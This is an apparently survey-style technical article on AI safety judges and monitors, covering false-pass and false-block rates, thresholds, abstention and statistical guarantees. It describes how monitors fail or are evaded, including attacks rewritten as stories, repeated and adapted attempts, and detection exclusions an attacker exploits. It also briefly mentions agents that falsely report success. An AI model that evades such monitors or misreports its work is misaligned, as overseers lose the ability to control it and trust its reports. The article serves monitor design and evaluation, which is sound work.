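# Limiting unsafe approvals by AI safety judges: one-sided error control, thresholds and abstention

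## AI safety judges, their two errors, and what agreement with people leaves out

An AI safety judge is a model that reviews another AI system's output or planned action and approves it, rejects it or gives no verdict. Developers use judges because people cannot read everything that a widely used system produces. They usually build a judge from a large language model (LLM). Some put a written policy in the prompt of a general-purpose model, while others train a smaller "guard" model only for this job.

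A judge can moderate a chatbot by checking each reply before the user sees it. It can also allow or block each command an AI agent proposes to run on a computer, as in the auto mode that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes. Or it can grade a safety test, in which researchers send a model thousands of harmful requests and the judge counts the unsafe answers. The damage from approving something unsafe depends on the use. A chatbot's user sees a harmful reply, or an agent's command can delete files that nobody can restore. In a safety test, the error does no immediate harm, but it makes the tested model look safer than it is, and people may release the model because of that.

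### The four outcomes

An item is either safe or unsafe, and the judge either passes it or blocks it, so a verdict has four possible outcomes. Two of them are correct. Passing an unsafe item is a false pass and blocking a safe item is a false block. Each error has its own rate, with its own denominator:

- The **false-pass rate** is the share of unsafe items that the judge passes, written P(pass | unsafe), where the bar means "given that the item is". Papers also call it the miss rate or false negative rate.
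- The **false-block rate** is the share of safe items that the judge blocks, P(block | safe). Papers also call it the false alarm or false positive rate.

In practice, "safe" and "unsafe" mean what human labellers decided. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, used an LLM judge to grade its tests, then had people label 500 of the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts.

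| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |

Judge and people agree on 454 of the 500, or 90.8%. The false-block rate is 43 out of 314, or 13.7%, and the false-pass rate is 3 out of 186, or 1.6%. (The paper itself gives the second figure as 3 out of 500. That denominator includes the safe items, so anyone could shrink the figure by adding more of them.)

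If the two errors were swapped, so that the judge made 43 false passes and 3 false blocks, agreement would still be 90.8%, but the false-pass rate would rise from 1.6% to 23.1%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance, would fall only from 0.81 to 0.79. *SARSteer* concludes from its table that the judge overstates how often attacks succeed, and that the reported success rates are therefore upper bounds. The swap would overturn that conclusion, because the judge would then understate how often attacks succeed.

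### Scores, thresholds and abstention

Most judges can give a risk score along with the verdict, for example a number between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely unsafe. Thresholds turn the score into a decision. With a pass threshold of 0.1 and a block threshold of 0.9, the judge passes everything that scores below 0.1, blocks everything above 0.9, and abstains in between. When it abstains, it gives no verdict and the item goes to a stronger judge or a person. Lowering the pass threshold lets fewer unsafe items through but also sends more harmless ones for further review.

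A score of 0.1 does not necessarily mean that one in ten items with that score is unsafe, so a developer has to choose the threshold empirically. This requires a calibration set of human-labeled items that were not used to build the judge. The developer runs the judge on these items, counts the errors that each candidate threshold would have produced, and picks a threshold.

A calibration set is only a sample, so the error rate measured on it can differ from the true rate. A threshold that let through 2 of 100 unsafe calibration items may let through 4 in 100 later. Careful methods therefore leave a margin. The chance that the true error rate exceeds the limit anyway, because the calibration set was too unrepresentative, is stated as δ, often 5% or 10%.

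### Guarantees of agreement

The usual way to validate a judge is to report its agreement with people, which is symmetric: a false pass and a false block each count as one disagreement. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, turned this figure into a guarantee. Their judge compares two texts and picks the one that people would prefer, but it gives a verdict only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Write ε for the share of wrong verdicts that the user will tolerate. The guarantee is then

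P(judge agrees with people | judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − ε,

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set.

The procedure starts from the strictest threshold. It counts the verdicts the judge would give on the calibration set and how many of those are disagreements. It then computes an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, which is the highest rate at which so few disagreements would still occur with probability δ. If the bound is at most ε, the procedure lowers the threshold one step and repeats the test. It uses the last threshold that passes before the first failure.

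Jung and colleagues tested this on a dataset of summaries with 500 calibration items, a target of 90% agreement and δ at 10%. A chain of three judges, from a cheap model up to GPT-4, met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data while giving a verdict on 55.7% of the items. When GPT-4 instead answered whenever its stated probability reached 0.9, it met the target in only 42% of the splits, which is why the calibration step is worth doing. In the figures behind *Trust or Escalate*, the share of items that receive a verdict drops from 96% to 29% as the target rises from 70% to 95%.

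Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, give a somewhat weaker promise in return for more verdicts. The user names a tolerable error rate, *SCOPE*'s plain-language summary gives 10% as an example, and the method picks the loosest threshold for which

(errors among the verdicts) − ε × (number of verdicts) ≤ −1

on the calibration set. Every verdict adds ε to a budget, every error spends 1, and the final −1 is a reserve for the next, unseen item. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, judges that never abstained were wrong 22% to 27% of the time. With ε at 10%, *SCOPE* held the error among verdicts to just under 10%, and coverage ran from 25% for a small judge to 54% for the largest.

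*SCOPE*'s 10% limit applies to its average error over many possible calibration sets. That average was 9.7% to 9.9%, so the error on a fair number of individual splits was probably above 10%. *Trust or Escalate* limits the chance that a user's particular calibration set leads to a bad threshold, which *SCOPE* does not do. This guarantee is more useful to someone who will calibrate once and then deploy.

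Both methods were made for pairwise comparisons, not for approving and rejecting. Counting the two errors alike makes sense in pairwise comparisons because the order of the answers is arbitrary, so choosing A when people prefer B is no worse than the reverse. A later paper, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), extends the selective guarantee to a judge that marks factual answers right or wrong. Accepting a false answer and rejecting a true one are different mistakes, but the method still counts any mismatch with the correct label as the same failure. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to picking the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers, and again guarantees agreement.

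Part of the difficulty is that these methods set a threshold on confidence. For a judge with risk score r, confidence is typically the larger of r and 1 − r, so it is high both for items the judge rates as clearly safe (r near 0) and for items it rates as clearly unsafe (r near 1). Requiring a confidence of 0.9 therefore sets a pass threshold of 0.1 and a block threshold of 0.9. A developer who worries mainly about false passes wants to move only the pass threshold, but changing the required confidence moves both.

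### The judge that passes everything

If 500 of 100,000 outputs are unsafe (a prevalence of 0.5%), a judge that passes every item without reading it agrees with people on the 99,500 safe ones, or 99.5% of the total. A judge that reads the items, with a false-pass rate of 2% and a false-block rate of 5%, agrees with people on only about 95%, even though it passes 10 unsafe outputs instead of all 500.

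| | Passes everything | Does real work |
|---|---|---|
| False passes | 500 | 10 |
| False blocks | 0 | 4,975 |
| Agreement with people | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| False-pass rate | 100% | 2% |
| False-block rate | 0% | 5% |

The empty judge scores four and a half points higher on agreement, and it also earns the formal guarantee. Suppose a user demands 99% agreement and draws a calibration set of 2,000 items, of which 10 are unsafe, as expected from the prevalence. The empty judge always reports full confidence, so the only set of verdicts to test is all 2,000, which includes 10 disagreements. The upper bound on the disagreement rate, computed as in *Trust or Escalate* with δ at 10%, is about 0.77%, below the permitted 1%. *SCOPE*'s sum is 10 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −10, well below the limit of −1. Both procedures certify the judge, and neither requires it to abstain on any item. The judge that catches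 490 of the 500 unsafe outputs would have to withhold verdicts to reach the same 99%.

The certificates are correct, even though the judge approved all 500 unsafe outputs. Its agreement with people is above 99%, and only 0.5% of the outputs it approves are unsafe. This second figure, the unsafe share of passes, depends on the prevalence of unsafe outputs.

A little algebra shows how general this is. With π for prevalence, the disagreement rate of a judge that always answers is

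π × (false-pass rate) + (1 − π) × (false-block rate).

If a judge disagrees with people on at most a fraction ε of items, and a fraction π of items are unsafe, its false-pass rate is at most ε/π. Here that bound is 1% divided by 0.5%, or 200%, so it doesn't limit the rate. Whenever unsafe items are rarer than the tolerated disagreement, a judge can meet an agreement guarantee and still miss every unsafe item.

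Demanding more agreement only partly solves the problem. A 99.9% target would exclude the empty judge in this example, but if only one output in 2,000 were unsafe, that judge would reach 99.95% agreement and qualify again. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the user would have to require 99.99% agreement to bring the false-pass rate down to 2% through agreement alone. That target allows only ten wrong verdicts of either kind in 100,000, so a judge with 4,975 false blocks would fail it even though its false-pass rate is already 2%.

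### The direction of error in real judges

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) provides evidence that balancing the test set does not solve the problem. A test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items would expose a judge that passes everything, since its accuracy would be 50%, but no one would deploy such a judge. The benchmark draws on seven existing safety datasets, which include harmful answers, disguised attacks, toxic conversation and harmless requests that sound dangerous. It takes 198 to 200 items from each, about half of them harmful, and asks every general-purpose model the same yes-or-no question about whether to flag the item. Six of these are open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and three more, two of them from OpenAI, serve as reference points. Accuracy here means agreement with the datasets' labels.

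| Model | Accuracy | False-block rate | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 81.5% | 16.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

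In the bottom two rows of the table, Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of the benign content and OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of the harmful content, but both have poor accuracy, so a buyer would probably avoid them anyway. The top of the table is more worrying because Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-5.4-mini are less than a point apart in accuracy, yet each one's false-pass rate is close to the other's rate of flagging benign content. Choosing gpt-4.1-mini over Gemma-2-9B gains two points of accuracy but more than triples the false-pass rate.

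Models built for moderation have the same problem. Hu also ran four dedicated guard models on six of the seven datasets. All four raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma missed so many partly because its policy covers only four types of harm, but a developer who uses it as a general filter will still get those misses.

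These are mostly small, older models, so the exact rates should not be assumed to hold for the strongest current ones. The rates also depend on the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the direction of error reversed in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, all with Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B. Some of OLMo's apparent leniency may therefore be a bias toward the second option. Rewording the policy while keeping the letters reversed the direction in only 1 of the 12.

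Other judges also make lopsided errors on other material. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests language models on human rights, LLM judges reproduced the human labels with reasonably high consistency, but three of them, Grok, Gemini and Fanar, missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant answers under every prompt tried. Fanar's ratio of misses to false flags was about fourteen to one with one prompt and twenty to one with another, and adding worked examples to the prompt reduced it to about five to one. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of safety questions, found no judge that was best on every measure. Its error rates exclude 119 outputs from one judge that the researchers could not read as either verdict. A system in use has to handle such outputs, and if it treats them as permission to go ahead, its real false-pass rate may be higher than the published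 one.

When harmful content is rare, weighing the two errors against each other can favor a judge that misses most of that content. Hu compared the six open general-purpose models at different prevalences of harmful content, giving each false pass a fixed weight relative to a false block. At a prevalence of 1%, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest weighted total of errors, although it misses 54% of harmful content. It still had the lowest total when a false pass counted ten times as much as a false block.

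## Choosing which error rate to limit, and how low

A designer who wants to limit unsafe approvals can express them as a rate in three ways. Each starts from the same count, the unsafe items that the judge passes, and divides it by a different total:

- The **false-pass rate**, P(pass | unsafe), divides by the number of unsafe items.
- The **unsafe share of passes**, P(unsafe | pass), divides by the number of items that the judge passes.
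- The **joint rate**, P(pass and unsafe), divides by the number of items that the judge sees.

### Converting one rate into another

Write π for the prevalence of unsafe items, f for the false-pass rate and b for the false-block rate. Then

P(pass and unsafe) = π f

P(unsafe | pass) = π f / [π f + (1 − π)(1 − b)]

The denominator in the second formula is the share of all items that pass, counting both the unsafe items the judge missed and the safe items it did not block. Conversely, the false-pass rate is the joint rate divided by π. It is also the unsafe share of passes multiplied by the share of items that pass, divided by π.

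A judge that makes each type of error 5% of the time could review the stream of 100,000 outputs, 500 of which are unsafe. The same judge could also review a red-teaming set of the same size, where half the items are unsafe because researchers have written so many attacks.

| | 0.5% unsafe | 50% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items passed | 25 of 500 | 2,500 of 50,000 |
| Safe items blocked | 4,975 of 99,500 | 2,500 of 50,000 |
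| P(pass \| unsafe) | 5% | 5% |
| P(unsafe \| pass) | 0.026% | 5% |
| P(pass and unsafe) | 0.025% | 2.5% |

The unsafe share of passes is about 190 times higher in the right-hand column, although the judge is the same. This rate means little unless the prevalence is reported with it.

### What each rate is good for

For a safety judge, the false-pass rate is usually the best one to guarantee, because it does not change with prevalence. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for LLMs that check whether citations are real, relies on the same property. Detection and false-positive rates measured on the benchmark apply at any prevalence, but the share of flags that are correct does not. This matters most when someone attacks the system. An attacker who sends ten times as many harmful requests gets about ten times as many unsafe approvals, but a limit on the false-pass rate still holds.

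However, a judge can reach a false-pass rate of zero by blocking everything. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested LLM monitors that read an AI agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. When Llama-3.3-70B reviewed eight actions at a time instead of one, its false-pass rate on retail tasks fell from 23.5% to 3.0%, but its false-block rate rose from 41.9% to 93.5%. It was rejecting nearly every plan, good or bad.

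The false-pass rate is also an average over whatever unsafe items the designer collected. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One of them, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed 8.6% of short attacks, 13.5% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and 20.7% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Of these three kinds, it would meet a 10% limit only on the short attacks.

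The unsafe share of passes matters most to a person who receives an approved output, since it is the chance that the output is unsafe. Limiting this share is a weak constraint when unsafe outputs are rare, because a judge that passes everything meets any limit at or above the prevalence. In the example stream, it would meet a limit of 1%. To hold the example judge to a 5% false-pass rate, the designer would have to set the limit near 0.026% and recompute it whenever the prevalence changed. The share can also rise when the judge passes no more unsafe outputs than before. If the judge blocked half of the safe outputs instead of 5%, it would still pass 25 unsafe ones, but their share of the passes would roughly double.

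The rate is also statistically difficult to limit because the number of passes in its denominator varies from sample to sample and may be zero. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) leaves the rate undefined for a system that accepts nothing. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, count an empty batch as zero risk.

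Bai and Jin also say to limit the joint rate when there is a fixed budget of harm. Multiplying the limit by the number of items gives the maximum expected number of unsafe approvals, so a limit of 0.025% allows an average of 25 per 100,000 outputs. They warn that a system can stay within such a budget by approving few but comparatively risky cases. For example, a judge that passed only 100 of the 100,000 outputs, 25 of them unsafe, would have a joint rate of 0.025%, even though a quarter of its approvals were unsafe. A limit on the joint rate, like one on the unsafe share of passes, also permits a judge that passes everything whenever the limit is above the prevalence of unsafe outputs.

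### Two published guarantees that limit something else

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* limits the share of all its verdicts that are wrong, rather than any of these rates. Its judge checks factual answers, at first from memory. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, it searches the web and judges again with the top three results. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains. Badshah and colleagues guarantee, in the same form as *Trust or Escalate*, that with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share α of the verdicts given are wrong.

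They call this share the false discovery rate. Statisticians usually keep that term for errors among positive findings, so a reader could mistake it for the unsafe share of passes. Here it counts both kinds of mistake. If the judge always gives a verdict, its false-pass rate can therefore again be as high as the limit divided by the prevalence. With a 10% limit and half of the answers false, that is 20%.

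The guarantee holds only for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but in practice the method tries many pairs on the calibration set and keeps the one that yields the most verdicts. One pair may look good by luck, so the paper adds a stricter variant that divides δ by the number of pairs (a Bonferroni correction). On easy questions, the limit may have no effect. In one test on trivia questions, the small model Qwen3-8B, used as the judge, got 16% of its verdicts wrong when it answered practically everything, and it still answered practically everything under limits of 20% and 25%.

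*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies generated text instead of verdicts. A guard model checks each claim as an LLM writes, and the LLM rewrites any claim that looks risky. The certificate is an upper bound on the average risk of the finished outputs across prompts. Since every prompt ends in an output, this average most resembles the unsafe share of passes. But an output's "risk" is the guard model's own estimate of whether it is unsafe, and the calculation uses no human labels.

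A harmful output that the guard model scores as safe therefore adds almost nothing to the certified average. The experiments used Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which both missed more than a third of the harmful items in Hu's tests. The rewriting probably makes this worse, because it removes the harm that the guard model can detect and leaves the rest. *C-SafeGen* certifies settings that keep the risk below 10%, but this does not limit P(pass | unsafe) or the other two rates when humans judge what is unsafe.

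### Setting the limit from costs

For a single item, the choice between passing and blocking comes down to expected cost, leaving aside the option to abstain, which has a cost of its own. Let p be the probability that the item is unsafe, c_pass the cost of passing an unsafe item and c_block the cost of blocking a safe one. Passing costs p × c_pass on average and blocking costs (1 − p) × c_block, so passing is cheaper when

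p < c_block / (c_block + c_pass).

If a false pass is 99 times as bad as a false block, the judge should pass only items with less than a 1% chance of being unsafe. If the two errors are equally bad, that threshold rises to 50%.

This rule needs a true probability, and a judge's risk score often isn't one. A designer can instead compare thresholds by the error rates that they produce on labelled data. Han and colleagues rank the settings of a monitor by

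U = (1 − f) − w b, where w = (1 − π) c_block / (π c_pass).

The formula follows from the expected cost per item, π f c_pass + (1 − π) b c_block. Dividing this by π c_pass gives f + w b, and the setting with the smallest f + w b has the largest U. One percentage point of false blocks therefore adds as much to the expected cost as w percentage points of missed unsafe items. If c_pass is 100 times c_block, w is about 2 at a prevalence of 0.5%, but only 0.01 on a set that is half unsafe. A designer who minimised expected cost on a red-teaming set without correcting for the difference in prevalence would choose a far stricter threshold than the same costs justify in ordinary traffic.

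Suppose a judge offers three thresholds on the stream of 100,000 outputs. The costs below are in units of one false block.

| False-pass rate | False-block rate | Unsafe passed | Safe blocked | Total cost if a false pass costs 100 | Total cost if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 50 | 995 | 5,995 | 50,995 |
| 5% | 5% | 25 | 4,975 | 7,475 | 29,975 |
| 2% | 15% | 10 | 14,925 | 15,925 | 24,925 |

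The designer should set α at 10% if an unsafe approval is as bad as 100 false blocks, and at 2% if it is as bad as 1,000. Lowering α from 10% to 5% prevents 25 unsafe approvals and adds 3,980 false blocks, or 159 for each approval prevented. Lowering it from 5% to 2% prevents 15 more and adds 663 false blocks for each. The designer should keep lowering α until the next step would add more false blocks than the unsafe approvals it prevents are worth.

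Few organisations can price a deleted database in units of false blocks. They may find it easier to say how many unsafe approvals they could live with. If that number is K a day, among N outputs, then

α = K / (π N).

Allowing five unsafe approvals a day in the example stream gives α = 5/500, or 1%. If the prevalence doubled, the same α would let ten through, so it is safer to use the highest prevalence that seems plausible. It is sensible to set the tolerable level of harm as a joint rate, then use it to calculate the guaranteed limit on the judge's false-pass rate.

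### Repeated attempts

A limit of α on each item is not a limit on each user or session. Someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again, and an agent may propose dozens of commands in one task. If each of m unsafe attempts passes with probability α, independently of the others, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − α)^m.

If each unsafe attempt has an independent 5% chance of being approved (α = 5%), the chance that at least one is approved is 14% over three attempts and 40% over ten. To keep that chance at 5% per session, the designer would need to limit the error rate per item to about 1.7% for three attempts, or 0.5% for ten.

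Real attempts are rarely independent. If a user resubmits the same text to a judge with no randomness, the verdict never changes, and the rate per session stays at 5%. Different wordings of one request also tend to pass or fail together, because the judge has the same weakness on all of them. Figures from Han and colleagues show how strong this correlation can be, though for false blocks. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed harmless plans for simulated app tasks five times, reading between one and eight actions each time, and wrongly rejected between 31% and 70.5% of them in each review. If its errors had been independent, it would have rejected about 99% of the plans at least once, but it rejected only 78%.

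If each of m attempts has a false-pass rate of α, the chance that at least one passes is at most m × α, even if the attempts are correlated. For three attempts at 5%, that limit is 15%. An attacker who learns from each refusal can exceed the limit, because the later attempts no longer have a false-pass rate of α. Short attacks got past the Gemini classifier 8.6% of the time, and attacks rewritten as stories did so 20.7% of the time. With three independent attempts, at least one would succeed 24% of the time at the first rate and 50% at the second. An attacker who finds a wording that works can also reuse and share it. A designer can reduce m by suspending accounts after a few refusals, but has to estimate α from attacks that someone has already adapted to the judge.

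Some harms require several approvals, such as three commands that must all run. Independent errors would then help the defender, since the chance that all three pass would be α³, or about 0.01% for α = 5%. Correlated errors make the real chance much higher.

### The case for limiting false blocks

Many systems limit the false-block rate instead. When unsafe items are rare, safe items make up most of the reviewers' work. The example judge blocks 5,450 outputs and only 475 of them, or 8.7%, are unsafe. In general,

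P(unsafe | block) = π (1 − f) / [π (1 − f) + (1 − π) b].

Halving the false-block rate would spare reviewers nearly 2,500 cases, while halving the false-pass rate would add only about 12. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A false-block rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails a day to the analysts, and 1.5% sends about 750.

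A detector that ranks items well can still raise far more false alerts than true ones when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over. One of them scores a random attacked run above a random normal run 88% of the time. Yet with a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raises 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs are attacked, and about 250 when 0.1% are. The false-positive rate can also affect which detector is the better choice. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, 57% of one detector's alerts would be correct at 1% prevalence, compared with only 13% of an ensemble's, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high.

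False blocks accumulate over a session just as false passes do. If errors are independent and the false-block rate is 5%, an agent that proposes 20 harmless commands has a 64% chance of being interrupted at least once. Han and colleagues point out that excessive blocking builds pressure to override or disable the monitor, and a disabled monitor lets every unsafe command through.

Which error rate to limit also depends on the available data. Safe examples are plentiful, whereas unsafe ones are scarce and go out of date as attackers invent new methods. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) therefore model only safe inputs and flag whatever looks unusual. They report how much unsafe content their detectors catch at a 5% false-positive rate.

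To choose thresholds for their Gemini probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. These weights apply to rates, and attacks are rare, so the weighting can still treat each missed attack as worse than a false alarm. In the formula of Han and colleagues, w = 10 means that a missed attack is treated as 20 times as bad as a false alarm at a prevalence of 0.5%, and 100 times as bad at 0.1%. The weighting is defensible, but it can let many attacks through. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and missed 42.5% of the attacks rewritten as stories, although its weighted test error was just 2.6%.

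A limit on false blocks cannot prevent such a result, because it sets the threshold using only the scores of safe items, for example so that 1% of them are blocked. The number of unsafe items that score below that threshold and pass depends on their own scores. A judge that ignores what it reads and blocks 1% of items at random meets the limit and passes 99% of the unsafe ones. Bista and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover detection. With the same 1% limit, their three models caught between 56% and 99.5% of the unwanted emails.

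Setting a fixed workload for reviewers does not limit how many failures a detector misses. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that report success on tasks they have failed. When each detector could flag 10% of runs, giving reviewers the same workload, a simple text classifier caught 72% of these failures and the strongest LLM judge caught 13%.

Efforts to reduce false alarms can also cause a system to miss attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13, were true attacks. Analysts reduce false alarms by adding exclusions to the detection rules, for example for a backup program that behaves like an intruder. In the rules the paper examined, 64% of the exclusions based on a file path matched a bare filename, so an attacker could escape detection by giving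 a file the right name. Each exclusion lowers the false-block rate, but that rate does not measure what else the exclusion lets through.

A designer can instead set a requirement for each kind of error. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether LLMs can predict another model's misbehaviour before it happens, calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct at a prevalence of 8%. A monitor that misses 25% of cases would need a false-block rate below about 2.8% to qualify, and no model in the benchmark met both conditions. When no judge can meet both requirements, the designer must choose which to relax. For irreversible harm, it makes sense to set a limit on the false-pass rate and then minimise the false-block rate within that limit, which statisticians call Neyman–Pearson classification.

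## Getting a usable score from the judge

Designers can adjust a threshold to get fewer false passes in exchange for more false blocks, but only if the judge outputs a score. If it outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", both error rates are fixed. Designers have four common ways to get a score.

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt asks for a one-word verdict, the designer can score the item by dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe". If the provider does not reveal these probabilities, the designer can run the judge several times with some randomness and use the share of runs that reject the item as the score. The designer can also ask the judge how likely the item is to be unsafe, or train a separate verifier on labelled items, often a small model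 that outputs only a score.

| Risk score | Possible values | Cost per item | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the "unsafe" token | Continuous in principle | One verdict | Access to token probabilities |
| Share of n runs that reject | n + 1 | n verdicts | Runs that vary |
| Stated confidence | Often a few round numbers | One verdict and a few more tokens | Nothing |
| Trained verifier | Continuous | One pass, usually of a smaller model | Labelled training data |

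Stated confidence is the easiest score to collect, but probably the hardest to set a fine-grained threshold on. If a judge answers "5%" for a third of all items, any threshold will pass either all of those items or none of them.

### Scores with no middle

Token probabilities can have the same problem when the judge reasons before it answers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared two kinds of guard for chatbots that handle images. GuardReasoner-VL-3B writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. ResponseGuard, a trained verifier with 2 billion parameters, reads the request, the answer and any image in a single pass, then outputs one number. The two were about equally good at recognising harmful answers, and the reasoning guard was somewhat better at recognising harmful requests. On the same graphics card, the reasoning guard took about 10 seconds and 238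 tokens per verdict, while ResponseGuard took 0.07 seconds.

The judges' scores differed far more than their accuracy did. About the reasoning guard, 99.8% of its verdict-token probabilities were 0 or 1, which left no range for tuning a threshold. Presumably the verdict only restates the conclusion of the written reasoning, so its probability reflects little of the doubt in that reasoning. With false blocks limited to 1%, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches.

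That test concerns false blocks, but a limit on false passes has the same problem. Suppose α is 5%, and 8% of unsafe items and 95% of safe items score exactly 0. Any pass threshold above 0 lets through at least 8% of the unsafe items, which exceeds the limit, and a threshold of 0 passes nothing.

Na tested only one reasoning guard and does not give ResponseGuard's recall at the same 1% budget, so the comparison is incomplete. The models ran in bfloat16, a compact number format that stores 0.999 as 1, so rounding may also explain some of the pile-up. A designer who sees scores like these can try scoring with the difference between the two verdict words' log-probabilities, computed at higher precision, before giving up on the judge.

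ResponseGuard's scores did allow for a threshold. When it referred onward the half of the items it was least confident about, its error on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

Repeated runs would probably not have given the reasoning guard a usable score. Na had it reason through each item five times, and two runs on the same item disagreed only 2.5% of the time for text and 7.8% for images. The share of runs giving a particular verdict would therefore also be 0 or 1 for nearly every item.

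### What votes can and cannot add

Harder material produces more disagreement. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to filter AI-written mathematical proofs before experts read them. Valid proofs are rare and rejecting one is a serious error, so the method limits the share of valid proofs that the judge rejects (false blocks). A safety judge needs a limit on false passes instead. The method carries over if unsafe outputs take the place of valid proofs, but the paper's error rates do not.

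The researchers collected 64 verdicts on each proof from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They chose a fairly weak model to simulate judging problems beyond the judge's ability. To compare voting rules, they repeatedly drew 16 of the 64 verdicts at random. The table gives the share of invalid proofs that each rule filtered out while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. The three test sets are Putnam100 (from a university competition), Hard2Verify, and FirstProof-Eval (research-level).

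| Rule | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a single verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Reject if any of 16 votes rejects | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Reject only if all 16 reject | 19.7% | 33.3% | 29.8% |
| Reject above the best vote share | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |

A zero means the rule rejected too many valid proofs, so the researchers replaced the rule with one that passes every proof. The adjustable threshold did best because the any-vote and all-votes rules are its two extreme settings.

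The any-vote rule, which rejects an item if any vote is a reject, is the strictest setting for a safety judge that still passes anything, but 16 votes may give too coarse a score for it. An unsafe item that the judge rejects in 10% of runs has an 18.5% chance (0.9^16) of getting no reject votes out of 16. With 64 votes, that chance is about 0.1%. The extra votes help only if the judge rejects safe items even less often, since otherwise the rule rejects safe items too.

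A judge needs more votes when the limit on wrongly rejecting valid proofs is strict. In one test on research-level proofs, Nie and colleagues did not allow the judge to reject any valid proofs. Increasing the votes per check from 10 to 30 then raised the share of invalid proofs filtered out from 39% to 57%. When the judge was allowed to reject up to 10% of valid proofs, a few votes were generally enough.

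However, voting only gives a better estimate of how often the judge rejects an item, so it doesn't help when the judge misreads a proof every time. Most of the gains from voting on whole proofs levelled off within a few dozen votes.

The OSVerify method did better by checking for specific errors. It searches the proof, whole and in parts, for possible errors, then checks each one 16 times. Each check votes on whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof, and the score is the highest share of yes votes that any single error receives. At the same 5% limit, OSVerify filtered out 70.4% of the invalid proofs in Putnam100, up from 38.4%, and 58.0% of those in FirstProof-Eval, up from 35.9%.

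Training the checking step on labelled errors raised these figures to 89.6% and 62.3%, but did not improve results on Hard2Verify. The training data included other Putnam problems, which may be why the step improved most on Putnam problems.

Computing this score takes many tokens, about 187,000 per proof for OSVerify on Hard2Verify. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam100 proof, voting filtered out 41.4% of the invalid proofs, OSVerify 86.2%, and the trained version of OSVerify 94.8%. Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same proofs they used for these comparisons, so the results are optimistic and carry no guarantee for new proofs. A safety judge could similarly look for specific policy violations and check each one, but the paper tested only mathematics.

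### Ranking matters, calibration mostly does not

A threshold separates items by the order of their scores, so it works as long as unsafe items score higher than safe ones. The score doesn't have to match the actual share of unsafe items, as a well-calibrated score would.

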